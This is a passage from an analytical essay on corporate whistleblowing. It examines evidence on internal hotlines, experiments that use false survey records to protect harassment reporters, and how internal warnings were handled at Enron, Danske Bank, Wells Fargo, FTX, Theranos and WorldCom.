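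Welch told Constantine Cannon that he and Stubben wanted to control for "year, industry, and firm". "Firm" could mean characteristics such as size, which would leave hidden differences in management between companies. It could also mean comparing each company only with itself in other years, which would remove permanent differences between companies. Even then, a new chief executive who improved everything at once would produce the same pattern of more internal reports and fewer lawsuits and fines.

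Trust raises a similar difficulty, because an employee who trusts the company is more likely to bring it a complaint and less likely to hire a lawyer. Welch and Stubben (2020) favour this explanation themselves, writing in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* that more reports reflect greater trust in management and a better flow of information to it. If trust explains most of the link between more reports and fewer lawsuits, a poster campaign that doubles the number of reports without increasing trust will prevent few lawsuits. Treating people well when they use the hotline may, however, help build trust.

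Company size could also distort the comparison. Large companies face more lawsuits, and the study found that companies with many employees tend to have fewer reports *per employee*. For these two reasons alone, companies with high reporting rates would face fewer lawsuits. The researchers controlled for size, but if the control was imperfect, some of this pattern would remain.

The delay between reports and lawsuits doesn't rule out reverse causation either. Lawsuits often last for years, so a company with many this year will probably have many next year. If its lawyers worry that opponents will demand its internal records, it may discourage staff from putting complaints in writing.

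Companies also differ in how they handle claims. A company that learns early that a complaint is true may settle it before anyone sues, or settle a lawsuit so quickly that it is seldom pending. A company that requires its employees to use private arbitration keeps many claims out of court. Dividing the draft's two three-year figures suggests that the average lawsuit also cost about 15% less at companies with more hotline use (0.796 ÷ 0.931 = 0.855). This result fits equally well with managers stopping problems while they are small and with managers settling cheaply and carrying on as before.

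Finally, every company in the study was a customer of one vendor. The results compare companies whose hotlines receive many reports with companies whose hotlines receive few, so they can't show what a company gains by opening a hotline. Some listed companies have lacked a hotline even though the law requires one. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counts 244 that had disclosed a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline as a material weakness since 2008. They would make a poor comparison group, since a company without a required hotline probably has other weaknesses.

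A later study by Welch and Stubben provides some evidence for a causal effect. It found that secondhand reports did more than firsthand ones to help companies avoid lawsuits and fines. Secondhand reports are more likely to accuse a colleague of something serious, while firsthand reports are more often about minor matters such as a broken thermostat. If good management alone explained why companies with more reports face fewer lawsuits and fines, the kind of report should matter less.

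They also found that reports with few details were particularly useful, apparently because the reporter wanted a conversation first. But the 2018 draft had counted detailed reports as a sign of an active hotline. One result compares companies and the other compares types of report, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to say which kind of hotline use a company should try to increase.

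### The vendor's version

In a white paper published in October 2018, about six weeks before the journal received the manuscript, NAVEX told compliance officers that "More internal reporting activity is always better." The study estimated an average across companies, so it can't show that more reporting is better in every case.

The white paper also claims that companies with more internal reports had fewer external ones, whereas Stubben and Welch describe no association between the two. It presents the 6.9% as the gap between companies with higher and lower hotline use, without mentioning how much their use differed.

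Elsewhere, NAVEX Global says that energy, drug and mining companies receive so many reports because they have more potential for misconduct. This may well be true, but the white paper's main conclusion rejects this interpretation of a high report volume. The paper does concede that well-run companies may simply be the ones that encourage reporting.

It also suggests that companies might use performance reviews to encourage reports. That would make the number of reports a worse measure of trust, because employees would have a reason to report things they would otherwise have settled in conversation.

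Other readers dropped the caveats. Pelletier, then a vice president of The IIA, told internal auditors that a hotline has a direct positive effect on "the bottom line". The researchers made stronger claims in their articles for managers than in the journal abstract, which describes only an association. By 2026 NAVEX had become more careful, warning in its benchmark report that there are no "right" outcomes in such data.

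Stubben and Welch say that many executive teams have told them their goal is to receive zero reports. The study gives a board good reason to abandon that goal, since a company can reach it by hiding the hotline's phone number, but no reason to set a target for more reports instead.

### What happens after employees go outside

Companies that face external reports show the opposite pattern. Stubben and Welch cite Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010) as finding that companies with more external whistleblowing later had more lawsuits and worse performance. Stubben and Welch conclude that external reports reflect a failure to deal with problems internally.

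Part of the contrast probably arises because people are more likely to go to a regulator about something serious, and because a public accusation gives other people's lawyers material for a lawsuit. Lawsuits could therefore rise after an external report even if the company's conduct improved.

Companies do seem to behave better after whistleblower allegations. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) used whistleblower cases from US government records to compare companies that faced allegations with similar companies that did not. Those that faced allegations significantly reduced their financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance relative to the others, and the effect lasted at least two years. But whistleblowers may tend to come forward when a company is behaving unusually badly, in which case some of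 the improvement would have happened anyway. The comparison corrects for this only if the other companies had been behaving about as badly beforehand.

If both findings are right, lawsuits can rise while misconduct falls. The reverse may also happen, which matters for the evidence on hotlines. The companies Stubben and Welch studied had fewer lawsuits, but lawsuit counts measure conduct less directly than Wilde's measures do.

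Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde compared enforcement actions for misleading accounts that involved a whistleblower with those that didn't. In an early version of the study, reported in Compliance Week's *Whistleblowers are even more costly than you thought*, penalties were 30% higher with a whistleblower and prison sentences were nearly twice as long. Whistleblowers may be more common in the worst cases, which would bring heavy penalties anyway. But if their evidence does raise penalties, a hotline could lower a company's fines by keeping witnesses away from regulators, without preventing any fraud.

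### Studies that use a change in the law

To separate cause from correlation, researchers need changes in reporting that are unrelated to how well a company is run. Court rulings and new laws sometimes cause such changes in external reporting.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied appeals-court decisions that increased financial incentives for whistleblowers under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The stronger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer investigations, and the government joined a larger share of cases. Companies don't control these court decisions, so good management is unlikely to explain the results.

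Berger and Lee studied more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, before and after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced the SEC's whistleblower rewards. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* reports that once the act took effect, the estimated risk of fraud fell by up to 22% at companies not already exposed to state whistleblower laws. That estimate is a score for how suspicious a company's financial reports look, not a count of proven frauds.

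Neither study isolates the effect of an internal hotline, nor does Stubben and Welch's. Welch said in his interview that he hoped to isolate it using differences between countries' regulations. The laboratory study *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) described evidence on how well internal systems perform as rare because they are hard to study in real organisations. Bigus and Momsen knew only of experiments on whether legal protection makes people more likely to report.

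Events that affect only internal reports are hard to find. In one study, employees sent regulators more safety complaints after unemployment insurance became more generous, presumably because they were less afraid of losing their jobs. Better insurance might encourage internal reports for the same reason. But it would also make people more willing to sue, so a researcher could not attribute a later change in lawsuits to the hotline.

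The EU directive offers a better opportunity because researchers could compare the later fines and court cases of companies just above and just below its 50-worker threshold. They would need many thousands of companies, since small firms are rarely fined, and would have to leave out countries where other important duties also begin at 50 workers.

A large company could more easily run its own test by promoting the hotline at a randomly chosen half of its sites first and at the rest a year later. Material lawsuits would be too rare to compare, but injuries, missing stock and resignations happen often enough to show whether the early sites did better during that year.

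## Experiments on anonymity and the cost of retaliation

Companies with busy hotlines face fewer lawsuits, but good management could explain both. Experiments rule out that explanation by randomly choosing which workers get a safer way to report. Most of these experiments test only one step between misconduct and its correction, which is whether people who have seen or suffered misconduct report it.

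### Four suspects or two hundred

An anonymous report still shows what its author knew, which can narrow down who wrote it. Suppose a report describes something an executive did in front of four colleagues. If he has no reason to suspect one more than another, each has a 1 in 4 chance of being the author.

The executive usually has a reason to suspect one person more than the others. One of the four may have objected at the time or complained before. If *N* people knew the fact, and the executive thinks one of them is *w* times as likely to have reported it as each of the others, he should estimate the chance that this person wrote the report as *w* ÷ (*w* + *N* − 1).

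| People who knew | All equally likely | One person ten times as likely as each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 77% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5% |

Anonymity therefore works well for a complaint about a policy that 200 people know about and badly for one about a private meeting. Each identifying detail in a report can narrow the group of people who could have written it. If 20 people received a memo and 12 attended a meeting, perhaps only four did both. A reporter can leave out one of the two facts, though that makes the report harder to investigate.

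The company's response can also expose a whistleblower. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) argues that hiding names in the reporting channel is not enough, because people can see which audits follow. If a company audits a department only after a complaint, every audit proves that someone complained.

### How a manager silences a witness

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) explains why this matters even if the company means well. It models an organisation that wants to stop misconduct, a manager who may be guilty of it, and an employee who knows whether the manager is guilty. The manager can threaten to punish the employee if the organisation intervenes.

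If an organisation intervenes only after a report, employees can avoid a manager's retaliation by staying silent. As long as the threat of retaliation works, nobody reports, and the manager never has to carry it out. An organisation that acts on every report, and only on reports, can therefore end up receiving none, which looks the same from the outside as having no misconduct.

The remedy is to weaken the connection between reporting and what the manager sees. The organisation can sometimes intervene when nobody has reported. It can also record some complaints that nobody made in a staff survey, which economists call hard garbling.

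False records change a victim's choice in two ways. A manager who learns of a complaint can't be sure it is real, and silence no longer guarantees safety, since a complaint may appear next to a silent employee's name anyway. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, express the choice as an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, a victim reports if

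*B* + (1 − *f*) × (*S* − *p* × *K*) ≥ 0

*B* is the personal satisfaction of speaking up, *S* is the benefit the victim expects from a recorded complaint, and *p* is the chance that the record leaks. *K* is the harm from retaliation, which rises with the manager's confidence that the complaint is real. The false-record rate, *f*, is the share of "no" answers that the system changes to "yes".

In an invented example, *B* is 1, *S* is 2, *p* is 0.5 and *K* is 10. Without false records, the sum is 1 + (2 − 5) = −2, so the victim stays silent. If a false-record rate of 20% creates enough doubt to halve *K*, the sum becomes 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 2.5) = 0.6, and the victim reports.

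### What a false-record rate of 20% hides

Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees whether their manager has harassed them, and 50 answer yes. The system records all 50 as "yes", along with a random 20% of the other 950. This adds 190 false complaints, for a total of 240.

Now the record of one employee leaks, and it is a "yes". Her manager can work out the chance that she really complained:

P(real | recorded yes) = 50 ÷ 240 ≈ 21%

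Without false records it would be 100%, and with a false-record rate of only 1% it would be 84%.

The protection is incomplete. Before the leak, the manager thought any given employee was 5% likely to have complained, and the record makes him four times as suspicious of this one. The protection is weaker still if he already suspected someone in particular. If he thought an employee was 50% likely to have complained, the record raises that to 83% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5)). False records therefore do little to solve the problem of the four suspects.

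The company can still recover the true total, because it knows the rate at which it added errors:

(24% − 20%) ÷ (1 − 20%) = 5%

The number of false records will vary by chance, so this estimate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues reduce the error by fixing the number before anyone answers. If the system selects exactly 200 of the 1,000 employees, the margin falls to about 0.7 points. But fixing the number gives employees less protection. If a manager knows that the system selected exactly two people in his team of ten, a third "yes" proves that at least one complaint is real.

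The estimate is nearly useless for a single team, because the margin of error is about 21 points in a team of 20 with independent errors. The company also cannot dismiss a manager over one recorded complaint when 79% of such records are false. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses, such as sending the manager to a training seminar, reviewing the manager more thoroughly or moving the employee to another team.

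Unlike a survey, a hotline doesn't collect "no" answers that a company could alter, but the company could use random audits instead. If five of its 100 departments produce a report, it could audit those five and 19 others chosen at random. The manager of an audited department would again see only a 21% chance that someone there had complained. The company would have to audit 19 departments that had produced no report, though some of those audits might find something. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* studies how to design random audits that guarantee a measurable degree of deniability.

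### Asking garment workers about their supervisors

Boudreau and colleagues tested false records at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. Its senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff. Direct questions seemed unlikely to reveal this, because in an earlier community survey of garment workers, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment but only 1% said they had experienced it. Several people can witness the same incident, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

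According to the trial's registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*, the experiment ran from September to November 2021. An independent research institute phoned workers outside working hours and interviewed 2,245 of them. The researchers dropped all 101 interviews by one interviewer who had not followed the procedure for recording answers, and one interview with a worker under 18. That left 2,143 people, 81% of them women.

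The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups, which combined three features:

- **False records.** Some workers got a direct question. Others first heard that the system would always keep a "yes" but would sometimes record a "no" as a "yes", so that at least one answer in five would be a "yes".
- **Rapport.** Some interviewers went straight to the survey after the usual introduction, while others first chatted about family and hobbies, in a short or a long version.
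- **Team identity.** Some workers had to name their production line and supervisor, and others did not.

The interviewer then read a list of acts and asked whether the worker's line supervisor had done any of them in the past year. Workers answered yes or no for each type of harassment, without specifying the act. Interviewers asked the control group the direct question and the questions about their team, without the extra conversation.

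| Type of harassment | Control group | Increase from false records, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 (1.5 to 7.4) | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.8) | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 (2.5 to 7.0) | 271% |

The relative increases look spectacular because the control rates are so low. In a group of about 400, they amount to six people who reported physical harassment and seven who reported sexual harassment. Among *all* workers who got the direct question, the rates were 1.9% and 2.8%, compared with 5.7% and 7.7% among those with false records. On that comparison, disclosure roughly tripled, whereas the table implies that it nearly quadrupled. The increases in percentage points are safer to quote. (An earlier version by Boudreau and colleagues gives 288%, 269% and 46%, so slightly different figures are in circulation.)

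Leaving out the team and supervisor had no clear effect, except perhaps on physical harassment. This was the treatment most like an anonymous hotline, but the resemblance was weak. The researchers had the workers' phone numbers from the human resources department, and a worker who gets a call about her supervisor on her own phone may not feel anonymous.

Rapport had no significant effect overall, but it may have encouraged women to disclose harassment and discouraged men, whose interviewers were women. False records raised the reporting of threats by 12 percentage points among men and 3 among women, although the sample included few men.

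### What the company had not heard

Boudreau and colleagues also asked workers who disclosed harassment under the direct question whether they had used one of the factory's internal channels. Of those who had suffered sexual harassment, 68% said yes. The reporting rate among all victims may be lower, because this figure leaves out those who were unwilling to tell the interviewer.

Based on these answers, about 1.9% of all workers had reported sexual harassment internally, while the survey with false records estimated that 7.7% had experienced it. If the victims who spoke up only because of the false records had not told the factory, about a quarter of victims had reported internally. The same calculation gives 27% for those who were threatened and 17% for those who were physically harassed. Surveys that ask witnesses directly whether they reported misconduct could also overstate internal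 reporting, because they could miss people who stay silent both in the survey and at work.

The researchers also estimate that 40% of teams had at least one victim of sexual harassment and that, in those teams, the chance of a second victim was only 8%. They infer that victims are often isolated, so a company that waits for two complaints before acting will miss most cases. This conclusion needs more caution than the previous one.

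But this estimate is based on about seven workers per team, and the teams had 53 members on average. If 7.7% of all 53 had suffered sexual harassment, the average team would have about four victims. The survey found few victims in its small sample of each team, but a whole team could still have several who don't know about one another.

The number of victims per team matters for reporting escrows, which hold a complaint until someone else accuses the same person. An escrow could protect victims by releasing their complaints together if each team has four, but it would hold most complaints forever if victims are alone. Boudreau's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a trial of escrows in Bangladesh's garment industry as work in progress. It also lists the harassment paper as under revision for the Review of Economic Studies, so the results above had not completed peer review by June 2026.

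### False records or kind words?

The interviewer explained the mechanism to workers in the false-record groups and also told them that the system made it safe to report an issue. The workers may simply have believed that assurance.

Boudreau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this. Every worker had heard a strong promise of confidentiality before agreeing to take part, yet those who were asked directly still disclosed very little. Later in the interview, all workers were asked whether supervisors obstruct requests for leave, this time with no answers falsely recorded. If the added reassurance had made workers more trusting in general, those who had heard it should have answered "yes" to this question more often, but they did not. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive.

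Confusion could also explain the increases, since workers had fewer than seven years of schooling on average. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of these workers as answering "no" to every harassment question, the increases shrank only to between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

Nobody checked whether the harassment had happened, so some of the extra complaints could be false. A worker might lie about a supervisor to get the supervisor's job. If that explained the extra complaints, the effect should have been larger among workers with at least eight years of schooling, which factories generally want supervisors to have, but it was not consistently larger. A malicious worker also had little to gain, because the only consequence of a complaint was a slightly higher total in a summary for senior management. Workers would have more reason to lie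 in a live system that punished managers.

A larger trial should help separate these explanations. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to interview 5,377 workers at three to five factories that supply an international clothing company. A third would be asked directly, a third would be asked with a false-record rate of 1%, and a third with a rate of 20%. Interviewers would give all three groups assurances that were as similar as possible.

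In the earlier example, a manager was 84% sure that a leaked complaint was real at a 1% rate, compared with 21% at a 20% rate. If workers reason this way, the 20% rate should produce more disclosures. If both rates work equally well, workers may value any deniability, however small, or may not think in probabilities. The researchers also ask workers about fatal accidents at the factory, and can compare the answers with newspaper reports to see whether the method leads people to claim things that never happened.

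The team reports that it has repeated its main result in a community survey and a pilot. The registration for the larger trial, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026), gave an end date of 31 March 2026 and in January listed the trial as still in development.

### Laboratory games and written scenarios

Randomised response, an older technique for sensitive questions, relies on respondents to give the false answers themselves. A person might roll a die in private, answer "yes" on a 1 or 2 whatever the truth, and answer honestly otherwise. But a frightened employee can ignore the die and say "no", and if most people do this, a "yes" is incriminating again.

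*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) compared the methods in laboratory experiments. As the theory predicted, false records led to more informative reports than direct questions. But randomised response worked much better than predicted, and some participants' false accusations produced a small but persistent error in the estimates. When participants could learn from other people's results, their behaviour moved closer to the theory's predictions. The version published in 2024 also found that false records outperform direct questions. The experiments suggest that a survey method can look good at first and get worse once staff learn how to protect themselves, so a company should not judge a new channel by its first month.

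Participants in laboratory experiments don't risk losing their jobs. Neither do participants in vignette studies, who read a short story about misconduct and say what they would do. Researchers can randomly give half the readers a story with an anonymous hotline and the other half the same story without one, so the difference in stated intentions is a real effect of the hotline on intentions. The meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran suggests that this effect may not carry over fully to behaviour, least of all where people fear retaliation, since participants in these studies face none.

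These experiments can still reveal side effects that a company should look for in practice. Suppose that 60 of 100 readers would tell a manager when the story mentions no hotline. When it includes one, 45 would tell a manager and 25 would use the hotline. Reports to managers fall by a quarter, but total reporting rises from 60 to 70. If only 10 used the hotline, total reporting would fall to 55. A study that asks about only one route can't show whether total reporting rose or fell.

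An emphatic promise of protection might also discourage people from reporting by reminding them that reporters need protection. A company can test this by randomly showing staff one of two versions of its hotline page and counting the reports from each. A channel can also do harm after people use it. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* is a 2023 laboratory study of this risk. Staff who see proven offenders escape punishment might conclude that misconduct is safe.

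### Making dismissal less costly

The other way to encourage reporting is to reduce the harm that retaliation does. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits in the United States, which reduce the income workers lose if they are fired. After benefits rose, workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Employers don't set these benefits, so good management is unlikely to explain the increase in complaints.

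Violations and penalties rose along with complaints, which suggests that the additional complaints were not simply frivolous. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. That pattern would be hard to explain if higher benefits had just made everyone more willing to complain.

*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, another version of the study, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is a projection, and no real law protects whistleblowers so completely. If the estimate is right, workers who now file 100 complaints would file about 137, so fear of dismissal suppresses about 27% of the complaints they would otherwise make (37 ÷ 137).

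That fear is only one reason people stay silent. Unemployment benefits don't help a worker whose colleagues stop speaking to her or whose supervisor gives her the worst shifts, and employee surveys suggest that such treatment is common. These complaints also went to a regulator, which can inspect and fine the employer. A worker who feels safer may still avoid the internal hotline if she expects the company to ignore her. But a company can apply the finding without a new law, for example by promising to keep paying anyone it dismisses within a year of a report until someone independent has reviewed the dismissal.

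## Corporate scandals in which internal warnings failed

Investigations of corporate scandals complement experiments on what makes people more willing to report, because they reconstruct who received a report and what they did with it. At Enron, Danske Bank, Wells Fargo, FTX and Theranos, somebody recognised the misconduct and told a person who could have acted. The process failed after that point, though not always at the same stage.

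Wells Fargo was the only company where many of the warnings came through a hotline. At the others, employees mostly wrote to executives or complained to company lawyers. These cases therefore provide evidence about how companies handle warnings, but little about whether a hotline is a good way to collect them.

### Enron limited the question

Enron used partnerships called LJM to make its finances look better than they were. Andrew Fastow, its chief financial officer, ran the partnerships, and the board had waived Enron's code of ethics to let him. Sherron Watkins, a vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in an anonymous letter, which a U.S. Senate report dates to 15 August 2001. She then identified herself and met Lay for about an hour.

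Watkins wanted independent lawyers and accountants to investigate. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2002, a member of Congress said that Watkins had urged Lay to keep out Enron's law firm, Vinson & Elkins, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, because both had conflicts of interest. Enron assigned the investigation to Vinson & Elkins, with help from Andersen.

*Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reprints the law firm's letter of 15 October 2001, which reports its findings and lists the limits it had agreed with Enron's general counsel. The lawyers would not second-guess Andersen's accounting advice, analyse every transaction or interview anyone who had left Enron. They would consider only whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a wider investigation.

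The investigators interviewed nine people at Enron, including Watkins, and two Andersen partners. They then held second interviews with the four people whose work Watkins had questioned: Fastow, the chief accounting officer and the two Andersen partners. One of her most serious allegations was that Fastow had a secret agreement that LJM would never lose money on its deals with Enron. Fastow denied it, the chief accounting officer knew of no such agreement, and Watkins admitted that she had only heard rumours of it.

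A former treasurer told the lawyers that he had raised Fastow's conflict of interest with Fastow himself and with Jeffrey Skilling, another top executive, and that it was still unresolved when he moved to another job. The lawyers concluded that no wider investigation was needed, although they worried about "bad cosmetics" if the deals ended up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. They gave the audit committee an oral summary. Enron began revising its accounts that month and filed for bankruptcy in December.

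Max Hendrick, the partner who signed the letter, defended the investigation at the trial of Lay and Skilling in 2006. According to Graczyk's *Outside law firm probed complaints*, he testified that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip and footnotes in financial reports. That was partly true, but when a vice president passes on a rumour of a secret agreement, that is a reason to look for documents. Watkins's warning was received, but the investigation failed because its agreed limits ruled out a search thorough enough to find them.

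### Danske Bank left allegations off the list

The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, served thousands of customers from Russia and other countries. About €200 billion passed through their accounts between 2007 and 2015. In its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle said it expected a large part of the payments to prove suspicious.

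On 27 December 2013 an employee of Danske Bank's Estonian branch, named in an order from the Danish Courts as Howard Wilkinson, sent a report headed "Whistleblowing disclosure – knowingly dealing with criminals in Estonia Branch". He wrote that a customer had filed false accounts in Britain and that someone at the branch had helped it file new false ones. He sent the report to a member of the bank's Executive Board and to employees in compliance, internal audit and the Baltic banking division, which earned money from such customers.

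The bank initially responded well. Internal audit sent people from outside the branch, and by 5 February 2014, 40 days after the report, the auditors had told Executive Board members that they could not identify the source of the customers' money or the real owners. A branch employee had told three auditors that the owners were unidentified because knowing who they were could cause problems for clients if the Russian authorities asked. The auditors recommended a full independent review of all the non-resident customers.

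After that, the bank's legal department hired an outside consultancy to investigate alleged misconduct by senior staff, but two members of the Executive Board overturned the decision. The legal department then asked the compliance department to close the matter and gave it what it called the "full list" of Wilkinson's allegations, which omitted his claim that staff were colluding with customers.

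Compliance had verified five of the 14 allegations it assessed and was still checking two. It had verified the other seven only partly or not at all, and it proposed very little action on them. In October 2014 an internal audit status report repeated a statement that the bank had investigated all the allegations. Bruun & Hjejle found no sign of further investigation. The only evidence they found that the bank had reported the matter to a regulator was an email mentioning an "informal call" with the Estonian regulator.

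The bank also took a long time to close the non-resident business, which produced 90% of the branch's profit before tax. In June 2014 the chief executive, who had been the Executive Board member responsible for the branch until mid-2012, told the board that speeding up the bank's exit from the region would be unwise because it might reduce the sale price. The bank ended the business at the end of 2015 and closed the last accounts in early 2016, two years after Wilkinson's first report.

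The public learned of the warning from a leak. *Russia Laundered Millions via Danske Bank Estonia*, published in February 2018 by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, described an internal report that linked one customer to Vladimir Putin's family and Russia's security service. According to Jan Olsen of the Associated Press, the Danish newspaper Berlingske said the leak showed that the bank's leaders had known of far more serious conditions than the public had been told.

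### Wells Fargo dismissed thousands and kept the sales goals

The American bank Wells Fargo gave its branch staff goals for selling accounts and cards. Some met them by opening accounts customers had not asked for. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the board's independent directors, traces the problem to at least 2002. Allegations reached the bank through its hotline, EthicsLine, and other routes. Investigators looked into them, apparently without pressure from the business, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 people.

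This system worked in individual cases. In December 2013 the bank's auditors rated the unit that handled such allegations "Effective", on the grounds that it identified violations and that the people responsible lost their jobs. But the system did not stop the misconduct, because each dismissed employee's replacement had the same sales goals. Substantiation rates and case closure times would not have revealed this problem.

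A manager in the investigations unit identified the cause as early as August 2004, writing that staff felt they could not meet the sales goals without cheating and were afraid of losing their jobs. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals, noting that two other banks had cut such dismissals by changing their incentives. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and others, and the directors found no evidence that it went any higher. In 2011, 13 dismissed employees from a California branch wrote to the chief executive, John Stumpf, that managers had condoned the practice and that it was happening across the retail bank. The bank set up a task force but did not announce the end of the sales goals until September 2016, 12 years after the manager's report.

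The bank handled complaints one at a time, which hid the pattern. In one draft for the board, staff estimated that the bank had dismissed about 1% of its regional bank employees for sales violations. At 1% a year, a branch with ten employees would see one such dismissal in a decade, and its manager could reasonably blame a bad employee. The human resources department had the records but made no coordinated effort to count the cases. The employment lawyers looked mainly at the cost of lawsuits by dismissed staff, which was trivial. All the sales cases over a year and a half had settled for less than $1 million. The audit committee received figures on sales complaints in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages, alongside figures on embezzlement and expense fraud.

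Directors asked for the total number of dismissals in May 2015 but did not get it. Staff deleted the 1% figure from the presentation during a conference call. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank and defended its sales model, presented to the board's risk committee with her colleagues. They reported 230 dismissals, all from one investigation. Including resignations, the actual totals were 1,229 for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014, together about 11 times the number reported.

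The directors had an interest in this account too. American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* notes that the four people who oversaw the investigation were all on the board. One was the chair of the risk committee, whom the investigation's report describes as vigorously questioning management. That report emphasises that nobody presented sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk until 2014. But the OCC's *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review*, the federal regulator's review of its own work, says the board had received regular reports since 2005 showing that sales violations were the largest source of EthicsLine cases. Both statements can be true, since the board's papers included the numbers without a warning. The regulator's examiners had received the same reports since early 2010, and its records do not show that they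 investigated the root cause either.

The directors' lawyers found no pattern of retaliation against employees who had complained about sales practices. This is weak evidence, because their review was unfinished and only three of the 11 former employees they wanted to interview agreed to talk. Separately, the bank's outside lawyers reviewed the files of 885 employees who had either given their names to EthicsLine and faced disciplinary or similar action within a year, or claimed retaliation in the press. They flagged eight files as raising concerns.

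Outsiders exposed the practice. The Los Angeles Times wrote about it in late 2013, and the city sued in May 2015. Allegations peaked in the quarter when the first articles appeared, then fell. The share of new accounts that customers funded dropped from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose to above 95% by 2016. The press coverage was not the only cause of the improvement, because the bank had already lowered its goals slightly for 2013. The falling share of funded accounts was a warning that the bank could have tracked all along without relying on anyone to speak up.

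### FTX paid and Theranos threatened

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, after its executives had misused customers' money through Alameda, an affiliated trading firm. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) describes what happened to employees who complained. Cleary, the examiner in the bankruptcy, relied largely on an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for the bankrupt company. FTX had not kept track of complaints, so Quinn Emanuel had to find them by reading severance agreements. It identified settlements worth more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers, and concluded that FTX's lawyers had not properly investigated their allegations.

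Daniel Friedberg, Alameda's general counsel and the chief compliance officer of FTX's American exchange, handled most of these settlements. The bankrupt company has sued him for allegedly helping to divert funds to executives. That case was still pending when Cleary reported.

One of the whistleblowers, a lawyer at Alameda, objected that the company was handling customers' money without the necessary licence. Friedberg dismissed the lawyer, who received $2 million after less than three months in the job. Another employee, who alleged market manipulation and insider trading, received $1.8 million after less than two months. FTX then hired that employee's lawyers on a five-year contract worth over $12 million. The lawyers had produced one three-page memo by the time FTX went bankrupt.

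An executive at the American exchange wrote a letter to founder Sam Bankman-Fried, Friedberg and one other person saying that the group was misleading regulators and investors. Friedberg told the executive he should not have written it and suggested he apologise to Bankman-Fried. The executive resigned in September 2022 with a settlement worth more than $16 million.

Each settlement ended a legal claim without addressing the alleged conduct. A proper investigation might still have missed the central fraud, because most of the complaints concerned trading, licences and weak controls. But one whistleblower alleged that FTX was mixing customers' funds with other money. Lawyers later determined that FTX had dismissed this person for inappropriate conduct, which shows that a complainant with a poor record can be right. The fraud came out after details of Alameda's finances became public in early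 November 2022 and triggered FTX's collapse.

Theranos claimed that it could run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, emailed the founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, in April 2014 about failed quality checks and selective use of data. She passed the email to the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, who oversaw the laboratory and sent Shultz a scornful reply. Shultz resigned. He had better access to a director than almost any employee has, because his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, was on the board, but his grandfather believed Holmes.

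Shultz became a confidential source for John Carreyrou, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. When Theranos suspected this in 2015, two of its lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house with legal papers and pressed him to name other sources. By his own account, he refused, and his parents spent over $400,000 on his legal defence. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015, 18 months after the email to Holmes. Erika Cheung, a former colleague of Shultz's, had complained to a federal regulator the month before. Theranos kept testing patients' blood throughout this period, and in 2016 it voided two years of results from its own device. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022.

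At FTX and Theranos, the people who decided how to respond to a warning also ran the business it concerned. Both companies were young, secretive and dominated by a founder, as frontier AI labs often are. Redesigning a reporting form would not have helped much while every report ended up with the same few people.

### Why WorldCom's audit committee acted

At the telecommunications company WorldCom, an internal warning led to public disclosure within weeks. In spring 2002 Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary network costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, who was responsible for the entries, asked her to postpone the audit, but she went to the head of the audit committee instead. The committee heard from her team and from Sullivan, who could not justify the entries. The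 board dismissed him, and on 25 June WorldCom announced that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion.

| Company | Who decided what to do | Their stake | From warning to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
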